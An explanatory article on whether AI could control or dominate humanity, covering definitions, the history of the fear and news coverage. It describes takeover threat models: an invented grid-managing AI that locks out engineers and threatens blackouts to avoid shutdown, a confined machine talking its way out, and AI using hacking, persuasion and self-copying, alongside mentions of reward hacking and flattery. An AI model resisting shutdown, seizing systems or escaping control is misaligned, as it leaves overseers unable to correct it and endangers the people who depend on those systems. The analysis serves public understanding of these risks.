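# Could AI come to dominate humanity? The public debate and its arguments

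## What would it mean for AI to control or dominate humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers broadly to computer systems that behave in complex ways that help to reach goals, such as winning a game, translating a letter or running a warehouse. The fear that such machines will take over the world caught people's imagination before computers existed, as the philosopher Vincent Müller notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and governments and AI companies now discuss it too. People often use words such as "takeover", "control" and "domination" interchangeably, but they have different meanings, so two people who disagree about whether AI could dominate humanity may have different events in mind.

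### Intelligence and superintelligence

Psychologists have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed many of these definitions and found a shared idea of an agent that acts in surroundings it does not fully know and does well or badly by some goal. They therefore summarized intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition includes goals because if something had no objective, nobody could observe its intelligence, and that intelligence would make no practical difference.

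To apply this to machines, they borrowed a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The agent takes actions, and the environment returns observations and a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The set-up does not involve consciousness or feeling. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are heavily biased, the best guess may be none or two, and an intelligent agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

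The AI researcher François Chollet uses a rival sense of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that he defines it as how efficiently a system learns skills that nothing had prepared it for. His ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. A machine trained on millions of legal cases might win in court, and so count as intelligent in the goal-achieving sense, but still be a slow learner. The goal-achieving sense is more useful for questions about power, since a skill is just as dangerous if it took a warehouse full of computers to acquire. But Chollet's sense matters in a struggle, because opponents do things that no training covered.

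The goal-achieving definition risks counting resources as intelligence. The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in many environments, but nobody would say it had made the person more intelligent to the same degree. If money counts as intelligence, then "the more intelligent party gets the power" is close to true by definition. The solution is to treat wealth, weapons and allies as part of the environment in Legg and Hutter's set-up, and to compare agents that start with the same ones. The definition then leaves open how far a more intelligent agent would get from a poor starting position.

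A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) places it well above artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Müller reports the complaint that some of the best-known proponents of the idea seem to assume, with little defence, that all minds can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Defining superintelligence task by task partly avoids this problem, but leaves open whether the tasks include the ones that matter for holding power.

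In December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. But Rendall and colleagues say superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility.

### Agents and misalignment

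An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a rough, slightly more demanding definition, in which an agent has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, does little of this on its own. But engineers can put it in a loop where a user states an objective, the model writes a plan, software carries out the plan, and the results go back to the model. Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but he expects people to build more and more agents because they can replace paid labour.

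Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Engineers often train a system by rewarding a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Many different goals could produce good behaviour in training, so that behaviour does not establish how the system will act elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues stress that misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. A system can also be misaligned without having power over anyone, as when a chatbot flatters users who wanted the truth.

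### Five outcomes that debate runs together

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power against humans' wishes. This version, familiar from films, requires AI systems that act to gain power.

Loss of control is a weaker condition than domination. Humans have lost control of AI systems when they can no longer correct, stop or redirect them. This can happen without the systems seeking it, and even a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts.

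In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject seldom say what people would lose control of. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People might lose control of AI systems, or they might lose control of the things they care about, such as a steady supply of food. Writers often imply that the first loss leads to the second without showing how. The second can also happen without any AI in charge, if AI disrupts enough of what people rely on, and systems far below superintelligence could do that. It seems clearer to use "loss of control" for the AI systems and "disempowerment" for the wider loss.

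Disempowerment means that humanity loses most of its ability to shape its own future, whether control is seized or gradually handed over. AI takeover is one route to it. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions two more. A group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI could spread into so many activities that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and steer.

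Bales's main point is that AI systems could acquire great power without humans losing theirs, depending on what power means. Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and when one party holds it illegitimately, the other is worse off. Power *to* do things can grow without making anyone weaker. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may gain wealth while the patients gain health. The standard argument that AI would seek power, known as instrumental convergence, concerns power to do things. To show that humans would lose power, the argument needs a further premise, for example that AI systems would take resources people need, or control people to keep them from interfering.

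Bales also distinguishes between incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to find food and shelter and build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say over where civilisation goes. As an example of disenfranchisement, he imagines people who keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Those people could live well and still have no part in most of what happens. Bales thinks the radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the existing arguments for expecting it are speculative.

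Human extinction would almost certainly end human influence, and Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives it as an example of permanent disempowerment. But people may also lose power and live on. Bales observes that they would be less safe, because those who care whether humanity survives would make fewer of the decisions. An AI could also kill everyone without ruling anyone, by using up resources that people need. The term "existential risk" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

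### Domination without interference

The remaining outcome, domination, is the hardest to spot, because nothing visible has to happen. To be dominated is to be subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. The philosopher Philip Pettit takes this idea from ancient Rome. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes a slave who does more or less as he likes because his master is kind and easily outwitted. The Romans still counted the slave unfree, because he could do so only while his master allowed it. American colonists had a similar complaint in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on them, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

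In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak at election time. Similarly, a superintelligence that nobody could overrule would dominate people, however well and kindly it looked after them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has pressed this worry.

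Not everyone accepts that an unused power makes people less free. On the rival view, which Pettit traces to Jeremy Bentham, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, so the subjects of an AI that ruled kindly would not yet have lost any freedom. Pettit replies that anyone who finds it absurd to call the slave in his example free has a reason to give up this view.

Pettit also holds that only an agent can dominate, though it may be a collective one such as a company, and that it must know it has the means to interfere. It is unclear whether an AI system knows such a thing in the relevant sense. A system without goals or beliefs could not dominate anyone, although its owner might use it to do so. The people dominated need not know about it. For Pettit, freedom requires only enough security that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. By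 that standard, people could live alongside very capable AI and remain free if they had dependable checks on it.

Bales uses "domination" to mean *illegitimate* power over others, so that the term doesn't cover cases like a basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their good.

### Four questions for any claim of machine rule

Anyone who claims that machines will come to rule people owes an answer to four questions:

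1. Is the machine able enough?
2. Would it seek power?
3. By what means would it gain power?
4. Would people resist, or would they consent?

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly split the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe into steps: whether AI systems would seek power, whether they would get it, and whether disaster would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates what a model can do from how it tends to behave.

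An argument that AI could overpower people can easily seem to show that it would try, and how. Rendall and colleagues write that keeping control of a superintelligence determined to thwart people would be like small children controlling an adult, or gorillas controlling humans. The comparison is about ability and assumes the determination to thwart people. Rendall and colleagues argue for that assumption elsewhere in the paper, and they suggest means the AI could use, such as hacking, persuasion and copying itself across the internet. Someone who repeats only the line about gorillas leaves out both the argument and the means.

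A machine could be a better chemist than anyone alive, yet only design a molecule when someone asks for one and then stop. However intelligent it was, it would have no goal once the molecule was done and no connection to anything it could seize, and it would give people nothing to resist or agree to.

Dung's argument goes further by including a motive. He argues that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so a misaligned AI would try to do it. He then reasons that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed. This is nearly true by definition if "capable" means able to overcome whatever people do in response. But then showing that AI is capable requires answering the third and fourth questions.

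Human resistance can also change what an AI has reason to attempt. An AI that used force would invite retaliation from people with AI systems of their own, so Bales suggests that it might do better to trade. If people hand over power willingly, AI systems can gain it without seeking it.

### Three scenarios

Three invented cases show how the terms apply. In the first, an AI agent that balances a country's electricity supply locks engineers out of the power stations and threatens blackouts unless officials leave it running. In the second, firms and ministries hand purchasing, lending and transport over to AI systems over thirty years, until nobody could run the economy without them. In the third, a president stays in office by using obedient AI systems to read citizens' messages and replace soldiers and clerks who might refuse orders.

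| Scenario | Outcome | Able enough? | Seeks power? | Means | Resistance or consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | Loss of control and domination; takeover if its power becomes decisive | Yes, at running and securing a grid | Yes | Command of electricity | People object; the result is open |
| Economy | Disempowerment and loss of control | Enough to replace staff | No | Dependence | Consent at each step |
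| Ruler | Domination and disempowerment of the citizens by a human | Enough to watch and police them | The ruler does | Surveillance and force | AI replaces people who might refuse |

The first case would be a frightening incident rather than a takeover if engineers cut the cables and restored the supply by hand the same night. An AI system that can seize a grid may be unable to hold it, so an explanation of how AI could take control has to cover both seizing and keeping it.

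On Pettit's account, people in the economy may not be dominated, because there may be no agent with the power to interfere with them at will. That changes if one company supplies all the AI systems and could switch them off. Consent is also unclear here, because each manager agreed to a single contract and nobody agreed to their combined effect.

The president's AI does exactly what he wants, so it is aligned with its user and under his control. Humanity also keeps its say over civilisation in Bales's sense, since even a single dictator's whims count as human influence, but the citizens have lost theirs. If the AI systems later stopped obeying the president, they would already be doing the work of his police and army.

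## Where did the fear of ruling machines come from?

Most of the early writers who imagined machines ruling people traced the machines' power to people's dependence on them, to revolt, or to speed, and did not think the machines had to be cleverer than their makers. Superior intelligence entered the argument around 1950, and it seems to have become the usual basis for the fear only between the 1990s and 2014.

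### Butler and the work of tending machines

On 13 June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He argued that usefulness to people shaped the evolution of machines as natural selection shapes that of animals, and that small watches might one day drive their bulky ancestors, the clocks, to extinction.

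Butler then asked what creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were building it. They were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect had been to humans. In his account, the machines' hold over people comes from the work of looking after them. He thought that every day more people were becoming slaves who tended machines, and more were spending their lives improving them.

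Butler expected machines to keep humanity alive, because they could not reproduce without people, and to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. He thought people would probably be better off. Their position would be much like that of Pettit's slave with the easygoing master. Butler still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and he wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, it would prove that people were already enslaved.

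Dependence on machines becomes a loss of control when people can no longer change how the machines develop. People also depend on wheat, but it does not rule them. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) suggests how such a loss of control could happen. A scholar in the novel argues that people who improve their machines prosper and those who make do with inferior ones suffer, so nobody can safely stop improving them. Machines, he says, "serve that they may rule". He reckons that if they all vanished at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. His readers are convinced, and after a civil war they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. A rival scholar replies that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade is an extension of a man's arm, which would mean they are not separate beings that could rule people.

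Butler said he was joking. In May 1872 he wrote to Darwin that his theory about machines was "obviously absurd" and that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He had put it in *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by a bishop with the same surname. His preface to the novel's second edition hints at the same book and calls the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot also takes Butler to be joking, but thinks he was ridiculing opponents of the machine age. That does not fit well with his own account that he was mocking a style of reasoning.

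The letter to Darwin may understate how seriously Butler took the idea, because he wrote it to assure Darwin that he had not been laughing at him. By Butler's later account, he also rewrote and enlarged the 1863 piece for a London paper in 1865 and then again for the novel. This shows that he was fond of the idea, but not that he believed it, and he probably did not expect steam engines to take over. The point about competition could still be sound, whether or not Butler meant it.

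### Forster's Machine that nobody understands

In *The Machine Stops*, the novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined people who depend completely on a machine. They live underground in identical rooms, where buttons bring them food, music, medicine and conversation. The Machine has no evident plan or ambition, and Forster focuses on how its makers lose the ability to direct it.

Part of the answer is specialisation. Each worker masters a portion of the instructions, and the better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours', until nobody understands the whole Machine. People serve it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". They also lose the alternatives when the authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface. Hardly anyone minds, because going outside has come to seem vulgar.

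Then things begin to break. When the music develops a fault, listeners complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward their complaints to the Central Committee, which accepts none directly. People get used to the bad music, the mouldy fruit and the stinking bath water. They become seriously alarmed only when beds stop appearing all over the world. By then the Mending Apparatus also needs repair, and the civilisation dies when the Machine stops.

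In the terms used so far, this is loss of control and disempowerment without a takeover. One of Forster's characters says of the Machine that "we cannot make it do our will now", and adds that it would let people die if it could work without them. Some human rule remains, since the Central Committee can expel dissenters to the surface, but Forster writes that the Committee only announces changes that no one in particular has caused.

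His story relies on a single Machine with no rival supplier and no engineers whose job is to plan for its failure. Real economies usually have both, so the argument depends on how strong the case is that they would lose them. The story also had little influence for a long time. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* essay on it reports that critics mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century, or treated it as a youthful folly.

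### Čapek's revolt of the workers

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took it from the Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. His robots are artificial people of flesh and blood. A factory sells them by the million as cheap workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. Humans stop working and eventually stop having children. One of the factory's scientists secretly alters some robots to make them more like people, and these robots come to resent their position. Their leader says he wants no master and wants to be a master himself. The robots rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

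Čapek's robots have a motive, which the machines of Butler and Forster lack. They also have the means, since they already do the work and carry the guns. In their manifesto they claim to be cleverer as well as stronger than people, and their leader has an unusually large brain, but the factory's commercial director blames their numbers. The company had altered only a few hundred robots, he says, but had sold so many that they were bound to win once they became stronger than humanity. The obvious model for the revolt is a slave uprising, which could succeed without the slaves being cleverer than their owners.

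The weak point is the robots' resentment, which a person had to give them. Someone who doubts that machines have feelings has no reason to expect them to hold a grudge. The victorious robots also face the difficulty that Butler noticed, because they cannot make more of themselves now that the instructions for making robots have been burned.

### Turing changes the premise

In the mid-1940s, newspapers printed fears about real "electronic brains", but these were still largely the old fear of servitude. Proudfoot quotes reports that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and turn people into "degenerate serfs".

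Alan Turing, the mathematician whose theoretical work underlies modern computing, discussed the prospect of machine rule in two BBC talks in 1951. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He thought thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them at some stage "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

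Turing gave reasons to expect machines to become more intelligent and concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control, but he did not say why they would want control or how they would get it. His mention of *Erewhon* does not fill this gap, because Butler's machines gain power by being indispensable and never have to outthink anybody. Turing kept Butler's conclusion but based it on the machines' intelligence instead of people's dependence on them. He also mentioned that people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought that people would still feel greatly humbled.

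Several scholars think that Turing, too, was joking. Proudfoot calls his attitude "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge", and according to an article from Oxford University Press (2018), he satirised both the hopeful and the fearful. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the talk of machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him smiling and sometimes giggling as he read out passages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), his best-known paper on the subject. That was a different text, although its humour is similar.

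But Turing had been making related points since 1947. In a 1948 report he listed the objections to intelligent machines, and the first was people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. He thought this unwillingness was purely emotional and as common among intellectuals as among other people, though intellectuals had more to lose. In 1949 he told *The Times* that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms in any field. In the 1951 talks he said such machines were "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within the next millennium if they arrived at all. He was probably serious about machines overtaking people and laughing at the wounded pride this would cause. It is harder to say whether he expected them to rule, because he gave the idea only one sentence and cited a satire.

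### Wiener on speed and literal purposes

Norbert Wiener (1960) took Butler's warning seriously in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* and explained how it could come true. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wanted to refute the belief that people can always correct the machines they make because nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in.

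His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to such things as the value and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had written the learning procedure but could not foresee what the machine would learn.

Wiener thought the danger came partly from speed. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. This is a good answer to Turing's remark about turning off the power, because people who can turn it off may not know that they should until it is too late.

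The other part of the danger is that machines take their instructions literally. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might win by the games' scoring while the country it was defending perished. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

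None of this requires the machine to be more intelligent than people. Wiener expected the human brain to remain better at some level for a long time, and he placed the danger well before that changed. He did have a second argument in which intelligence matters. People want a slave to be clever and also obedient, he wrote, and complete intelligence does not go with complete subservience. He suspected that many a clever Greek slave had dominated his Roman owner. But the examples of the factory and the missiles stand without it. (In other writings he also worried about rulers who would use machines against everyone else.)

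Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal later that year. He argued that a machine is not a genie, because it has no will of its own and its apparent intentions are those of its programmer. But the bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by following instructions. A better objection is that the ruin is an accident, and the owner can shut the factory the next day. Speed and literalness explain how a disaster might begin, but not why machines would stay in charge afterwards, unless the first mistake is as final as a nuclear war.

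### From Good to Hawking: intelligence becomes the main ground

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Turing had expected machines to improve their thinking by talking to one another, and Good gave a stronger reason to think they would surpass humans.

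Good was hopeful about the machine, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building it early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is the whole problem of control, and Good did not solve it. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

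Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a forecast. At a NASA-sponsored conference in 1993, he said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He would be surprised, he said, if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This is a nearly pure comparison argument, since Vinge inferred from the machines' greater intelligence that they would escape human control.

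Vinge described how a confined machine might escape. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could surely think of helpful advice that would also set them free. In this example, a machine could deliberately exploit the gap in speed that Wiener had described. But Vinge doubted that speed alone was enough, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran fast for a thousand years.

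In 2014 the argument reached a mass audience. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Huffington Post* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. That December he told the BBC that an AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, with their slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be "superseded", a word that, as Proudfoot notes, Turing had used before him. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a book-length account of how greater intelligence could yield power. Shortly after it appeared, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes".

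This history follows a few famous texts, so the dates are rough, but the change between them is large and has plausible explanations. Computers had started to do mental work, which steam engines never did. The argument from intelligence also avoids the main objection to Čapek, because a machine could outthink people without resenting them. The argument is also short, and readers can understand the point about rabbits without being told how the machine would seize an army or a power station.

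The older arguments survived in other forms. In later versions of the revolt, the machine has no grievance and resists people because they stand in the way of its goal. Norbert Wiener's account of machines that follow instructions literally shows how a machine might acquire a goal that nobody wanted. One writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss risks from AI, was struck by how much Wiener's paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* overlaps with the forum's themes.

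Dependence became a supporting argument. Vinge made a point much like Butler's about competition. He argued that people would not simply stop automating, because every advance brings such an advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, revived Butler's fuller argument about dependence in a *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He quoted a passage, similar to what Butler had written for fun, warning that people might come to rely on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy was appalled by Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in his reasoning.

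| Author | Date | Source of machine power | Superior intelligence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863, 1872 | People must tend and improve machines they cannot live without | No |
| Forster | 1909 | Reliance on a system nobody understands | No |
| Čapek | 1920 | Revolt by armed workers who have become stronger than people | No, though the robots claim it |
| Turing | 1951 | Machines outthink people | Yes |
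| Wiener | 1960 | Speed, and literal pursuit of a badly stated purpose | No |
| Good | 1965 | Machines design ever better machines | Yes |
| Vinge | 1993 | The same, plus talking their way out of confinement | Yes |
| Hawking | 2014 | Self-redesign that outpaces biological evolution | Yes |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Superior intelligence turned into practical power | Yes |

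## How do news media and public figures describe the prospect?

By 2014 well-known scientists were warning that machines might outthink people and take over, but researchers who track news coverage of AI find that most of it is about jobs, fake content, privacy and bias. The public figures who warn of machine rule disagree about what the danger is. Some want to stop AI from becoming more intelligent than people, while others want to stop it from doing particular things, such as resisting being switched off.

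### How much of the news is about takeover?

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) contains the broadest count. It covers English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the 16,312 articles that mentioned harmful effects of AI and sorted the harms into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

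| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, sexual harassment |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control that leads to war, misalignment |
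| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

About one in fourteen articles on the harms of AI mentioned an existential risk. Those that did made up less than 3% of all 42,853 articles the researchers could download.

These figures are rough. GPT-4o's sorting scored only 0.60 when compared with that of two human coders, on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers kept the six categories that GPT-4o recognised best and dropped six others, including one on structure and power. The categories also split up the fear of machine rule. An article about losing control of a financial system too complex for anyone to understand counted as societal, and one about trusting AI over human judgment counted as cognitive. Butler and Forster would have thought those were the main danger. So the 7.2% mostly measures how often journalists mention the sudden and deadly version, and mentions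 of the gradual version are counted under the other categories.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers looked more closely at six countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa) over the same period. They used a different set of seven categories, on which GPT-4o scored 0.90. Among the 12,385 articles that reported harms, the two most common subjects were socioeconomic and environmental harm (from 25.1% of articles in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa) and malicious use (from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia). The category that includes over-reliance and loss of human agency was the least common, at 9.3%. A category for failures and limits of AI systems reached 20% in the United States, but it includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and machines that wipe out humanity, so it doesn't show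 how many articles were about AI takeover.

Coverage varies somewhat with an outlet's politics. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. In the United States, Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and "loss of control over human civilization", while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose "crude guardrails" are easy to break. But right-leaning outlets wrote much more often about people misusing AI, for example to "push a leftist agenda", and left-leaning outlets worried about the far right misusing it. Right-leaning outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few outlets that published a lot could account for the pattern.

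The most influential American newspapers had even less to say about takeover in the year before ChatGPT. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it tended to criticise it as hype. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. There were exceptions, such as a writer in *The Washington Post* who suggested that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

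Vicsek and colleagues also found that an article's tone depended on whom the journalist quoted. Of the articles whose only sources were people with a stake in the AI product, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of articles with no such source. Since then, the heads of AI companies have become some of the best-known people warning about AI, so quoting insiders could now produce more alarming stories.

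News coverage of AI surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the ranking of topics apparently changed little. *Framing Generative AI* (2026), a study of *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, found that societal and economic effects were still the most common subjects.

These counts therefore give little support, at least up to 2024, to the belief that the press is full of takeover stories, which is common even among specialists. According to Vicsek and colleagues, AI experts in a 2022 study thought the public heard too many fantasies of superintelligence and too few stories about ordinary AI. People may believe this partly because a small share of a very large number of articles is still a lot of articles. The counts also treat a front-page warning and a passing remark alike. None of them covers 2026, when politicians were introducing bills against superintelligence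 and AI agents were breaking into companies' systems, so the share may well have risen since.

### Does the news give AI a mind?

Journalists who write as though AI systems think and want things could make AI domination seem likely without mentioning it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, describes public discussion as "replete with metaphors" that blur the distinction between a tool and a mind.

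In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) examined how often news articles describe language models as agents. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024, of which 1,631 were mainly about language models. They then searched for sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject and checked by hand what the model was said to be doing. Of the 1,631 articles, 742 (45.5%) described a model as acting. Only 144 (8.8%, or 0.8% of all the articles about AI) described one as thinking, knowing or understanding. The researchers found no article that described a model as having feelings.

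Much of the 45.5% may be ordinary grammar, since "ChatGPT wrote the essay" is the shortest way to say what happened. Some of the language about minds was hostile, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". But only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject denied that it was an agent, so readers seldom saw an explicit correction.

*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) found that being "human-like" was a distinctive theme in 240 British articles on generative AI from 2023, but not in articles on big data. However, a machine can seem human-like because it chats pleasantly, without seeming likely to dominate humanity. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared descriptions of language models in health care and found the most extreme examples on TikTok and Reddit, such as "my chatbot cares about me".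 The language of news reports fell between these and the drier language of research press.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit think the problem with AI news is that it presents AI's arrival as inevitable. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They describe the coverage as a "technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part as well as report. In this drama, AI's effects might be good or bad, but nobody can avoid them. Magalhães objects that this portrayal serves the interests of big technology companies, and says journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist.

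If he is right, the loss of control described in the news is the public's inability to stop companies, and the machines themselves have not yet done anything. The university's account gives no counts, so it is hard to say how common such coverage is. Reporting AI as inevitable is also reasonable if competition really does make it hard to stop, as Butler's scholar thought.

### Contests, robots, bombs and species

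Stories about machine power often rely on a few familiar images. These are examples of framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and each implies part of the argument.

The most familiar description of the prospect is a contest between human and machine. When the chess champion Garry Kasparov played IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, a match he lost, *Newsweek* put him on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and in 2023 OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 model had passed a simulated bar exam. In September 2026, after a model had solved nearly all of a very hard set of mathematics problems, the Chinese outlet QbitAI ran the headline "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"

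Contests are good evidence of ability, and they have proved wrong many people who said that a machine would never win. But they have rules, equal starting positions and an agreed end, and Deep Blue could do nothing to Kasparov except beat him at chess. So even a long string of victories is no evidence that machines would seek power. Mathematics fits the image of a contest especially badly because it has no opponent. In Bales's terms, a machine that proves a theorem gains power to do something but not power over mathematicians, although it may take some of their work.

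Popular images of hostile AI draw on James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, in which a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and its robots have metal skeletons and glowing red eyes. The physicist Max Tegmark has complained that news stories about the dangers of AI typically come with a picture of an evil-looking armed robot, and suggest that robots will rise up because they have become conscious or wicked. He says AI researchers do not worry about this scenario. Counts based on the words in articles leave out such pictures, so they may understate how often readers think of a robot uprising.

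The plot of *The Terminator* explains the danger better than the image of its robot skeleton does, because it describes a specific way for an AI to gain control. The armed forces connect Skynet to their weapons and trust it to run them, which does not require walking robots. The skeleton has become the symbol because misplaced trust is hard to show in a photograph.

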